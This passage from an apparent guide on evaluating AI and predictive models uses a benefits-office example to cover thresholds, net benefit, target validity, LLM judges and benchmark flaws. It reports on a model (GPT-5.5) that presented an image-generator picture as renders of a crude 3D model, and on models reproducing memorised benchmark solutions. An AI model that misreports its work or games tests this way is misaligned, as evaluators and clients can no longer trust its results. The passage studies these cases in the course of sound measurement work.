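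The negative result at 50% applies to this list of 1,000 claims and does not show that the model ranks claims badly. An office that needed a 50% chance of an overpayment to justify a check could check only the claims that the model rated above 50% and leave the rest of its 1,000 places unused. If the model were well calibrated in that range, checking those claims would be worthwhile.

Choosing the threshold *p* is the hard part. The office might accept nine needless checks for each overpayment it finds if an officer only reads a file, but not even one if payments stop during the check. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, which traces the formula to Peirce, acknowledges that the profit from a true positive and the loss from a false one are unknown in most applications. Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary when the threshold isn't based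 on real harms and benefits.

Doctors deal with this uncertainty by using a range of thresholds. When clinicians from different countries discussed ADNEX, their thresholds for advanced surgery ran from 5% to 40%. A decision curve plots net benefit across such a range. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) suggests labelling the curve's axes "benefit" and "preference" to make clear that the threshold expresses how much someone minds each kind of mistake. If one model has the highest curve over the whole range, people with different preferences can agree to use it.

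The curve should include the options of acting on everyone and on no one. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 women with malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 with benign ones, for a net benefit of 0.44. Giving every woman advanced surgery would have had a net benefit of about 0.43, because nearly half of them had cancer. The model was better by only about 0.01, which a reader could not tell from the 0.44 alone.

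Organisations sometimes try to avoid weighing missed cases against false alarms by choosing the threshold that maximises the Youden index (recall plus specificity minus 1), but this also implies a weighting. Van Calster and colleagues point out that the index treats recall and specificity as equally important, which makes the base rate the best threshold. For the benefits office that would be 5%, so it would be accepting 19 needless checks for every overpayment without having discussed it. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, likewise distinguish accuracy as measured by the Youden index and ROC analysis from the usefulness of a model's decisions.

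### Which measures to report

Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures for medical models that predict whether something will happen. They checked whether each measure is "proper", meaning that a model with the wrong probabilities cannot, on average, score better than one with the right ones. They also checked whether it either measures purely statistical performance or properly reflects the consequences of mistakes. Seventeen measures met both conditions, and the researchers warn against using the other fifteen. They recommend reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the condition. They consider precision and recall acceptable as additional descriptive measures.

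Comparing models on a measure that isn't proper can favor the one with less reliable probabilities. Adjusting ADNEX's probabilities to fit the new patients better improved calibration but worsened accuracy and most of the other summary measures of classification. Someone choosing between the two versions on accuracy would therefore have picked the unadjusted one, despite its poorer calibration.

F1 was the only measure to fail both conditions. It is a popular average of precision and recall, and equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where FN is the number of false negatives. The benefits office's model has an F1 of 0.47. If the office defined correct claims as the positives, the same predictions would score 0.96, because F1 leaves out the true negatives and the new definition changes which claims those are.

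Many researchers disagree with this advice when positives are rare. They argue that the AUC then looks too favourable, because it doesn't reflect how hard it is to achieve good precision and recall together, and they recommend F1 or the area under the precision-recall curve. Van Calster and colleagues reply that the AUC measures only how well a model separates the two groups, and that the rarity of a condition is a separate matter from the harm a mistake does. They are right that missing a rare disease can do a little harm or a lot. The critics have a point too, since a reader who sees only an AUC of 0.9 may not realise that most of the alarms are false. Reporting precision beside the AUC would solve that problem.

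For the benefits office, much of this dispute has no practical effect. If every candidate model must fill the same 1,000 places from the same claims, each extra overpayment found means one fewer false alarm and one fewer miss. Precision, recall, accuracy, F1 and net benefit then all improve together, so the models rank the same on each of them, though their order by AUC might differ. The choice among the other measures matters when the lists differ in length, or when the office wants to know whether even the best list is worth checking.

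*Metrics reloaded* (2022) presents recommendations from more than 70 experts on choosing metrics for software that analyses biomedical images. The experts start from metrics already in common use, adapt them where necessary, and match the choice to the problem. Their field includes tasks that the recommendations of Van Calster and colleagues don't fit and make no claims about. For example, a program that marks lesions on a scan has no natural number of true negatives, because nobody can count the spots where it rightly marked nothing. Benefits claims are easy to count, so the office is closer to the medical decisions that Van Calster and colleagues consider, although a doctor's decision about one patient, unlike the office's decision about a claim, doesn't usually use up one of 1,000 places.

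### Sampling error and subgroups

The office's recall of 70% comes from one month. If that month's 500 overpayments are treated as a random sample of those the model will be used on, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is therefore about 70% plus or minus 4 points. This margin depends on the number of overpayments, however many claims the office handles. With 50 overpayments, it would be about 13 points. Early guidance on testing medical models recommended at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller of the two outcome groups, and more precise ways to calculate the required sample size are now available.

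Experts disagree about whether to give such intervals for net benefit. Van Calster and colleagues recommend intervals for the other measures but not for net benefit, and note that the question is under debate. Hoessly advises showing the uncertainty. An office that has to decide today should choose the option with the higher expected net benefit, however wide the interval. If it can wait, it can use the interval to help judge whether another month of testing would be worthwhile.

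The office can also split its results by group. Suppose 2,000 of its claims come from self-employed people, and the results divide as follows.

| | Self-employed | Everyone else | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Overpayments | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Overpayments found | 50 | 300 | 350 |
| False alarms | 250 | 400 | 650 |
| Recall | 50% | 75% | 70% |
| Precision | 17% | 43% | 35% |

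The model finds a smaller share of overpayments among self-employed claimants than among others. It also flags about 13% of the self-employed people who claimed correctly for a needless check, compared with 5% of other correct claimants. If a check is worthwhile only when the chance of an overpayment is at least 20%, the list as a whole has a positive net benefit, but the checks on self-employed claimants do more harm than good because their precision is only 17%. The office could check fewer self-employed claimants or look for better information about irregular incomes.

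The gap in recall is 25 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. If the smaller group had only 20 overpayments, the margin of error on that group's recall would be about 22 points, and the office would have to combine several months of data before drawing a conclusion. The office should also choose the groups beforehand, as it did its thresholds.

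VA has had this difficulty with its 57 regional offices, which decide veterans' claims for disability payments. GAO's *Veterans' Disability Benefits* (2014) reports that VA reviewed about 21 claims a month from each office to estimate its accuracy, but did not calculate confidence intervals. GAO calculated them for 2013 and found that the office in first place might not differ meaningfully from any of the next 34. VA also did not weight its results to reflect how it sampled claims. With weighting, Los Angeles would have dropped from 46th place to 56th, so managers who relied on the published order could have praised or corrected the wrong offices.

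### What counts as one case

The same department's results show how much accuracy can depend on the unit counted. In 2026 it reported 94% accuracy per issue and 83% per claim, according to FedTech's *The AI Use That's Producing Results for Federal Agencies*. An issue is one medical condition for which a veteran seeks compensation, and a single claim can contain several. In GAO's example, the department wrongly decides one of the five conditions in a claim. The claim then counts as 80% accurate per issue and, if the mistake affects the veteran's benefits, 0% accurate per claim.

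A gap of this size can arise when claims contain several issues. If every claim contained three, and the department had an independent 94% chance of deciding each one correctly, it would get 0.94³, or 83%, of claims entirely right. But three is an assumption chosen to fit the gap. The department told GAO that the average was 4.9 issues per claim in 2013, up from 2.8 in 2009, and five independent issues would give only 73%. Errors may cluster in the same difficult claims, which would leave more claims entirely right, or the average number of issues may have changed since 2013.

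The two rates also count different errors. If an officer rates a condition at 10% disability instead of the correct 20% and the veteran's overall rating stays the same, the mistake lowers the issue-based rate but not the claim-based rate. GAO estimated that counting all such errors would have lowered the claim-based rate for 2013 by about 2 percentage points.

A veteran who wants to know the chance of being paid correctly needs the rate per claim. A manager who wants to know whether staff are getting better at individual decisions needs the rate per issue, since the rate per claim can fall merely because veterans list more conditions. When a member of Congress asked about the gap between the two rates at a House hearing in April 2026, officials replied that the issue-based rate gives more detail about errors and is now their main internal measure, according to The Nimitz Group's *Faster,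 Better, or Both?*. That is a reasonable choice for training staff, but it also gives the department a headline figure 11 points higher than the rate per claim.

GAO recommended that the department publicly explain how it calculates the two rates and what their limitations are, and now lists the recommendation as implemented. In 2025, the Veterans Benefits Administration's *Detailed Claims Data* showed both rates together. News coverage can still obscure the distinction. MeriTalk reported a "claims-processing accuracy" of 94.02%, which readers could easily take to mean that 94% of claims were right. The benefits office has a similar choice of unit. Its 70% recall is the share of overpayments the model finds, which may differ from the share of overpaid money it finds.

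Neither rate measures an AI system's performance. GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* credits AI-assisted tools with raising the issue-based rate to 93.95%. In the same article, a senior official says the automation gathers information and staff make every decision. The rate therefore covers the tools, the staff and the rules they follow. If a tool overlooks a medical record and an officer finds it, the decision still counts as accurate.

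Both rates also depend on which claims the reviewers see and which errors they notice. In 2013 the department selected claims for review but then dropped about 10% of them because they had moved between offices. Claims moved in this way the year before were 82.6% accurate, compared with 86.5% for the rest, so leaving such claims out may have made the published figure too high. The department's inspector general (VA OIG) later criticised the reviews themselves in *The STAR Program Has Not Adequately Identified and Corrected Claims-Processing Deficiencies* (2020). When a reviewer misses an error, the decision counts as correct in both rates.

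## Does the quantity being optimised stand for the intended goal?

The benefits office can use measures of predictive performance to see how well its model predicts the target variable. But the office chose that variable, and another choice would have produced a different list of claims to check.

### Two targets for one list

The model currently learns from whether an officer recorded any overpayment at a past check. The office could instead train it on the amount overpaid, with €0 for every claim that had no overpayment. The model would then rank claims by expected amount, which is the probability of an overpayment multiplied by its average size. A claim with a 60% chance of a €200 overpayment has an expected amount of €120, and one with a 15% chance of a €2,000 overpayment has an expected amount of €300, so the amount model would rank the second claim higher. The two models might, for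 example, give these results when each fills the same 1,000 places.

| Target variable | Overpayments found | Average size | Money found | Needless checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any overpayment | 350 | €400 | €140,000 | 650 |
| Amount overpaid | 250 | €900 | €225,000 | 750 |

If the office wants to lose less money, the amount model looks better, because it finds €85,000 more. But its recall is 50% instead of 70%, and its precision is 25% instead of 35%. The office would also reject it under the agreed test, which was to abandon any model that found fewer than 300 overpayments. That test relies on the assumption that the overpayments on every list have the same average size.

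To gain the extra money, officers would check 100 more people who had not been overpaid. The gain is €850 for each additional needless check. Staff make 1,000 checks either way, so the drawback is mainly the harm to these claimants. An office that would give up €850 to spare one person a needless check should keep its present target.

Neither model is trained to find people who receive too little. An underpaid claim has a recorded overpayment of €0, like a claim paid correctly, and the office has been counting it among its 9,500 "correct" claims. Training therefore pushes both models to rank it low.

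### Validity as an argument from evidence

The office has to argue for its choice of target. Another performance score can't show which target is right, because each model would be scored against its own target. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) follows educational and psychological testing in judging validity separately for each claim based on a score. The same score can support one claim well and another badly.

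The further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the more evidence it needs. The office's count of 350 is direct evidence that the model finds claims that officers would record as overpaid, but not that the records are right or that the model reduces losses. The narrower claim still holds without evidence for the wider ones. Similarly, Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a system's success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that it can do textbook linear algebra, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert.

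*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, a position paper (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), adapts a four-level framework from political science. The background concept is everything people might mean by a term, such as "payment error". The systematised concept is one explicit definition, such as "the claimant received more this month than the rules allow". The measurement instrument is the procedure for applying the definition, here an officer's check and its accompanying form. The measurement is what the officer enters for a particular claim.

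People can then argue about the definition separately from whether officers apply it correctly. Wallach and colleagues complain that AI developers often go straight from a broad idea to a measurement instrument, which leaves it unclear what they have measured. The office would do this if it trained its model on whichever field the form happened to contain.

Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, had already applied this reasoning to computer systems that deal with socioeconomic status, teacher effectiveness or the risk of reoffending. Developers infer these constructs from things they can observe, and each inference rests on assumptions that may be wrong. Jacobs and Wallach argue that testing these assumptions can reveal likely harms before deployment.

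### Kinds of evidence and how to collect them

**Content validity** is the extent to which a measure covers the relevant parts of a concept. The office can check it by listing everything its goal includes and marking which items the target variable records. The target variable "any overpayment" leaves out the amount overpaid, underpayments and the harm done by checks. Claimants and officers should see the list, because they may notice gaps that the data team would miss. In one of Wallach and colleagues' examples, a measure of demeaning language does not cover calling people with disabilities "inspirational", an omission that members of that group are well placed to point out.

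The cases in a test also need to be representative. TREC is a long-running series of evaluations in which research teams test search systems on shared tasks. In its early tests of web search, several teams used the hyperlinks between pages and concluded that they didn't help and probably made the results worse, although hyperlinks are extremely useful in web search. *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to tasks and relevance criteria that did not represent how people used the web. A test made up of research questions, for instance, would give little credit to a method that excels at finding a company's home page. The teams' agreement did not make their conclusion more reliable, because they all used the same unrepresentative test. The office can at least compare the mix of claims in its test file with the mix that arrives each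 month.

**Convergent validity** is agreement with another, already validated measure of the same thing. Officers can provide evidence of it by re-examining a sample of past checks without seeing the original findings. Thomas and colleagues point out that when two evaluations conflict, nobody can tell which is mistaken without knowing how valid each one is. The re-examination should therefore be better than the original check, with more time and the complete file. Agreement can also mislead, since officers who learned the same mistaken rule will make the same mistake.

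A measure also needs **discriminant validity**, meaning that it does not just reflect something else. One data scientist interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues considered measuring how ill patients were by their length of stay, but noted that someone might spend 12 hours in an emergency department for reasons unrelated to illness, such as crowding or understaffing. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* cites a model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury predicted strokes. These records mostly indicate that a patient uses a lot of health care. At the benefits office, thorough officers probably record more overpayments than hurried ones, so the model may partly learn whose claims get a thorough check. The office could test this by assigning similar claims to officers at random and comparing how many overpayments each one records.

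**Predictive validity** is the extent to which a measure predicts later events that should follow if the measure is right. The office could check how many past findings of overpayment survived an appeal and how often the money was repaid. Such evidence can be convincing without being conclusive. Another data scientist interviewed wanted to measure the "academic work ethic" of new university students, and did so by predicting their school grades from their test scores and treating grades below the prediction as a sign of poor work ethic. The measure closely matched who later stayed on and graduated. But a student with a demanding job might also get lower grades than expected and then drop out, so the result does not show that the measure captures work ethic.

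**Consequential validity** is about what happens when people use the measure. After introducing the model, the office can track who waits longer for payment, which groups receive more checks and whether eligible people stop claiming. Because of Goodhart's law, it should also watch for changes in the measure itself. Some theorists dispute that consequences are part of validity, but the office needs to know about them either way.

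Salaudeen and colleagues warn that no single checklist can establish whether a target stands for the intended goal. One kind of evidence can support a target while another counts against it, as happened with an algorithm widely used in American health care.

### A health programme that predicted cost

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and attention from nurses. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to decide whom to consider. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these algorithms. The researchers had rare access to its inputs, its predictions and what it was designed to predict, and to the patients' medical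 records.

The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict the cost of their care the next year. It did not use race as an input. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration by the programme, and doctors received a prompt to consider those above the 55th.

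Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, and in the top 5% they were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked calibration separately for each group, using the algorithm's own target of cost, would have found little wrong.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. They had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of about 26%.

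The two results are consistent because Black patients with the same number of chronic conditions cost an average of $1,801 less a year. All the patients had insurance, but the researchers list other possible obstacles to care, including transport, work and childcare, discrimination, and distrust of the health system. When equally ill people receive different amounts of care, a model that predicts cost accurately will underestimate the needs of those who receive less.

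To measure the disparity, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The proportion of patients above the 97th percentile who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Summaries of the study often give these figures, but the second describes a hypothetical ranking without the gap in health, not the output of any model the researchers trained.

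In another experiment, the researchers trained three models in the same way, changing only the target variable: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. They tested the models on patients whose data they had not used for training. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring 3% for the model trained on total cost and 26.7% for the one trained on chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Those it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model.

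Doctors had the final say on enrolment for most patients, but they corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Choosing those with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions within each band would have given 26.9%.

This evidence comes from one hospital, and the number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy, since someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. The laboratory results make it unlikely that the disparity comes only from how the researchers counted conditions. A larger uncertainty is whether the sickest patients gain most from the programme. Health systems assume they do, but the study compares patients' needs without measuring how much each patient would benefit.

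Later researchers have used the case to develop checks for other projects. Users of the bias checklist, which its developers tested on hospital readmission models, consider whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tests a method called AEquity on the same problem. It reports that, with a sample of 1,024 patients (3% of the available data), the method could identify which of total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions was the biased target. If the result holds elsewhere, a team could compare targets before building a full model.

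*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of inputs affects who gets selected for the same health programme. Adding an input can improve predictions of a proxy while making the score a worse guide to the goal. For example, distance from a hospital might help to predict spending because people who live far away get less care, even if they are just as ill.

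There is some disagreement about whether ordinary validity checks would have prevented the mistake. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional evaluation would have approved cost as a reliable measure of health care use, and so would have cleared the model. That seems right if the evaluators had set out to measure use. But the programme was meant to find people with complex health needs, and comparing the scores with chronic conditions in each racial group is a fairly ordinary test of validity. Evaluators would have missed the mistake if they had tested the wrong construct, or had looked only at the overall correlation between cost and illness, which is high.

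### Who decides which goal counts?

Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was reasonable in one respect, because the programme was partly meant to save money. The wider industry also judged such tools by how well they predicted cost. The Society of Actuaries, for example, used this measure to compare ten of the most widely used algorithms. Hospitals that want to save money and those that want to help their sickest patients have reason to choose different targets, and which aim is better cannot be determined from data.

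Jacobs and Wallach describe fairness as an "essentially contested" construct, meaning that people hold different theories of what it is. In their view, many apparent disagreements over formulas are really disagreements over these theories. The benefits office could easily have such an argument. Its finance director might want to find the most money, while its head of claimant services might want to find people who receive too little. The data team might prefer "any overpayment" because a yes-or-no record is easier to predict than an amount.

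The law should first narrow the choice of target. If it entitles people to a certain payment, the office can't ignore underpayments merely because correcting them costs money. Beyond that, the person responsible for the whole service should decide, after hearing from claimants and officers, and should give reasons in writing. The data team should not make the decision by default, but it can provide a table showing what the office would find and whom it would check under each target.

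Wallach and colleagues argue that policymakers, users and marginalised communities can debate an explicit written definition, but may struggle to engage with a choice that exists only in code or in instructions to annotators. This is a good argument for consulting people, but it doesn't help decide whose view should win when taxpayers and claimants want different things. In an earlier version of the paper, they concede that understanding a problem better does not automatically lead to better policy.

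### Working with the data that exist

Even when everyone agrees on the goal, the data may not contain a good target. The fifteen data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed judged possible targets by five criteria:

- validity
- predictive performance
- simplicity
- portability, or how easily a definition transfers to another place or institution
- the resources needed to build and maintain the model

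These criteria often conflict. The head of a team that scored school essays gave up a model with several targets because it made the code less reliable. Someone working on an online mathematics course could have measured learning better with more tests, but did not want to take more time away from lessons.

Predictive performance has an advantage in these conflicts because it is a single number, so a firm cutoff is easy to set (an AUC of 0.7 in one case). Validity has to be judged from several kinds of evidence, so that standard is easier to relax without anyone noticing. A target can also be easy to predict because it is closely related to the model's inputs. In the diabetes project, the new target was kidney function, and the inputs included kidney measurements closely related to its definition, so better performance could partly reflect this overlap.

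Guerdan and colleagues object that much advice on validity assumes a team defines a construct, designs a measure and then collects the data. Most data scientists start with data that someone else collected for another purpose because, as one said, "you can't create data that don't exist." Requiring them to choose the target before they train any model could also stop them from discovering the target's flaws. A data scientist who worked on animal diseases revised one definition with a vet 20 to 30 times, using the cases it had misclassified, and accepted that about 10% might still be wrong.

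The objection is a good reason to let teams revise their targets, but they still need to check whether a revision serves the goal. Wallach and colleagues also expect practical limits to force teams to change a definition. Guerdan and colleagues themselves suggest that teams set minimum standards for each criterion before starting, because in several projects they saw evidence of people lowering their standards for validity to gain performance or simplicity.

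A minimum standard sometimes ends a project. One data scientist had a model that accurately predicted the results of coeliac disease tests. The clinic wanted to use it on everyone, but only patients who already looked ill to a doctor had taken the test. (Records that exist only for selected cases also make it harder to measure a system's effect.) The team found no solution and stopped. The data scientist later learned of a statistical method suited to the problem, so it may be worth asking a specialist before giving up.

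Other projects already have the data for a better target. Obermeyer and colleagues trained their model of chronic conditions on the same patients as their model of cost. The benefits office presumably knows the size of past overpayments, since it has to ask for the money back. It could try that amount as a target without collecting new data.

Underpayments are harder because the office may never have recorded them. It could add a field for them to the form officers complete at each check, and check some randomly chosen claims so that the records don't come only from claims that looked overpaid. Until it has enough of these records, it can truthfully say only that its model finds overpayments, not payment errors in general.

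## How is performance measured when the system writes, answers or carries out tasks?

The benefits office can count the overpayments on its model's list because every claim is either overpaid or correct. Its website chatbot is harder to score. If a claimant asks what to do after moving in with a partner, dozens of differently worded answers could be right, and a fluent one could still leave out the deadline for reporting the change. Software that compared each answer word for word with a stored one would reject most of the good answers. The office has five main ways to judge the chatbot's answers.

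| Method | How the office could use it | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic test | Software checks that the answer links to the right form | Writing the test, after which each run is nearly free | Anything that the test's writer left out |
| Rubric | A grader ticks off listed points, such as the deadline and the documents needed | Expert time to write each list, then a grader's time for each answer | Faults that nobody listed |
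| Paired preference | A grader reads two answers and picks the better one | A grader's time for each pair | Whether either answer is good enough |
| Expert acceptance | An experienced officer decides whether the answer could go to a claimant unchanged | Skilled time that the office needs elsewhere | Trouble that appears only when a claimant acts on the answer |
| LLM judge | A language model grades the answer by following written instructions | A small fee for each answer, plus human grades to check the judge | Faults that the judge cannot recognise |

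Automatic tests suit tasks that leave a result software can inspect, such as a changed record or a working program. Developers often use them for agents, which are generative systems that take a series of actions, such as searching files and filling in forms. But an agent can pass for the wrong reason. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites an evaluation in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline booking tasks. This can happen when the right response is to refuse a request, because the booking looks the same whether the agent applied the rules or never started. The office should run its own tests on a system that does nothing, just as it compared its model's accuracy with that of a rule that flags no claims.

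A rubric lets less experienced graders apply an expert's knowledge, but work can meet every item in it and still be poor. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem when grading freelance projects, especially design work. They instead had graders judge whether a reasonable client would accept the work as a whole.

Researchers often convert paired preferences into Elo scores, a system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 of winning a comparison. These scores only measure how systems compare with each other, so the chatbot with the highest score can still send half its users to the wrong form. To address this, Mazeika and colleagues include human professionals in the comparison and fix their score at 1,000 as a baseline.

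Experts disagree with one another, and a simple percentage can hide how much. Mazeika and colleagues report agreement above 94% between their graders. At the time, the best system completed only 2.5% of the projects acceptably. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5% would agree about 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²), nearly always because both said no. Cohen's kappa is a statistic for two graders that corrects for chance:

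κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

A chance-corrected agreement statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no such statistic. The papers were hand-picked, so the proportion may differ in the field as a whole.

Conversations are also harder to test because the chatbot's later answers depend on what the claimant says. Developers often have a second language model play the user. Caban describes a study of retail tasks in which agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Agents did worse on hard tasks, and better on moderately difficult ones, with simulated customers than with real people.

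### Correcting an LLM judge

An LLM judge can grade thousands of answers overnight, but it will reject some good answers and accept some bad ones. Its sensitivity is the share of good answers that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of bad answers that it rejects. The answers it passes are therefore a mixture:

Observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

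Solving for the true rate gives

True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the judge passes 80% of the chatbot's answers, including 95% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. The true share of good answers is then (0.80 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30), or about 77%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 769 are good and 231 are bad, and the judge passes 731 of the good ones and 69 of the bad ones, 800 in total.

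The observed rate is only three points too high here because the two kinds of mistake largely cancel out. If the share of good answers fell to 40%, the same judge would pass 56% of all answers, and the office would see a fall of 24 points when the real fall was 37. A judge is useless if its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because it then passes good and bad answers at the same rate. The formula can't correct for such a judge because it would have to divide by zero.

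To estimate the judge's error rates, officers can grade a random sample of the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, a review written for economists, explain that such a sample can support valid conclusions even if the AI's labels are biased in unknown ways, because researchers estimate the errors from the sample instead of assuming them. Without a random sample, researchers must make assumptions about how the model behaves from one setting to another. Dell and Rambachan also warn that AI makes it easy to produce many versions of a measure by changing the model or the instructions. If the office tried ten sets of instructions for its judge and reported only the best result, it would make the same mistake as testing a useless model six times and reporting the best month.

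The margin of error depends on how the office uses the human grades. Suppose the judge grades 5,000 answers and officers grade 200 of them. If the office estimates sensitivity and specificity from those 200 and puts them into the formula, the result is 77% with a margin of error of about 6 points, which is no better than using the 200 human grades alone. The office can get a smaller margin from the same grades by working out what share of answers is good among those the judge passed (about 91% here) and among those it failed (about 19%). The estimate is then 0.80 × 91% + 0.20 × 19%, which is again 77%, but with a margin of about 4 points. Officers would have to grade about 360 answers to get that margin without the judge.

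This second method needs a random sample of the same 5,000 answers. The first formula can also use sensitivity and specificity from an earlier month, provided that the judge's error rates have not changed. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives good reason to doubt that they stay the same when the system changes. The Center built an LLM judge for the Remote Labor Index, which it developed with the company Scale, and tuned the judge on four earlier models until it accepted about 3% of their projects, close to the 3.3% that human graders accepted. With two newer models, the judge accepted far more work than human graders did, 17.9% compared with 6.25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 18.8% compared with 8.33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

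Even if the judge accepted all of GPT-5.5's good projects, it must also have accepted at least 12% of the bad ones. For the earlier models, that share can't have been much above 3%. A correction based on the earlier models would have removed almost none of the exaggeration.

One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and supply realistic pictures of its 3D model, but the 3D model was crude and the attractive picture came from an image generator. A grader can notice this only by opening the 3D file in the right software, which AI systems still do poorly. The judge still ranked the AI models nearly correctly, so it could help the office choose between two versions of a chatbot. To state what share of answers is good, however, the office needs new human grades each time it changes the chatbot or the judge.

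### Succeeding every time

A pass rate usually describes a single attempt at each task, but an organisation may need a system to succeed every time. If an agent succeeds in 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row. To raise that chance to 90%, it would need to succeed in 98.7% of attempts. An agent with a 90% success rate is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight attempts, but this is useful only if someone can identify a successful attempt. A buyer should find out how many attempts a supplier's figure allows.

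The attempts may not be independent. An agent might always succeed at 90% of tasks and always fail at the other 10%. Its average would still be 90%, but it would succeed eight times in a row on 90% of tasks instead of 43%. The office would find this agent easier to manage, because staff could learn which tasks to keep for themselves. The office can tell the two agents apart only by running each test task several times.

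Requiring higher reliability also limits an agent to shorter tasks. METR, a nonprofit group that tests AI models, estimates "time horizons" for them. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours for the 50% horizon but about 70 minutes for the 80% horizon. Both estimates are rough, and the 80% horizon could be anywhere from 27 to 170 minutes. The horizon does not measure how long a model can run continuously, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* points out.

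### Benchmarks as evidence of useful work

Buyers often see benchmark scores before running their own tests. A benchmark is a shared set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare systems. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, while 40.7% included tasks constructed for the purpose, such as questions about fictional conversations. Only 53.4% of the articles presenting them gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Most benchmarks (81.3%) relied at least partly on exact matching with a stored answer. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the others could not easily tell whether one system's lead over another was due to chance.

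The choice of tasks can also distort a score. Bean and colleagues found that 27.0% of benchmarks included material chosen partly because it was readily available. They give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

The review covers conference articles up to 2024. Its exact percentages are uncertain because two reviewers who coded the same 46 articles had an average chance-corrected agreement of only 0.524. But so few benchmarks used complete real tasks that moderate coding errors would not change the overall conclusion.

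Two programming benchmarks show that realistic tasks don't guarantee a sound test. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems taken from real bug reports in open-source software. A model solves a problem if its code change makes a set of failing tests pass without breaking others. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers remove problems with bad tests from a larger set, and it became a standard measure of programming ability.

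OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many bad tests remained in the benchmark. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out.

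OpenAI deliberately audited hard problems, so faulty ones are probably less common in the benchmark as a whole. But the faulty 59.4% of the 138 audited problems comes to 82, or 16% of the full 500. A programmer who had never seen the solutions might therefore struggle to score much above 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%. Some models had evidently seen the solutions. OpenAI got models from three companies to reproduce original fixes or exact wording from the problems, and its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. The research organisation Epoch AI also labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

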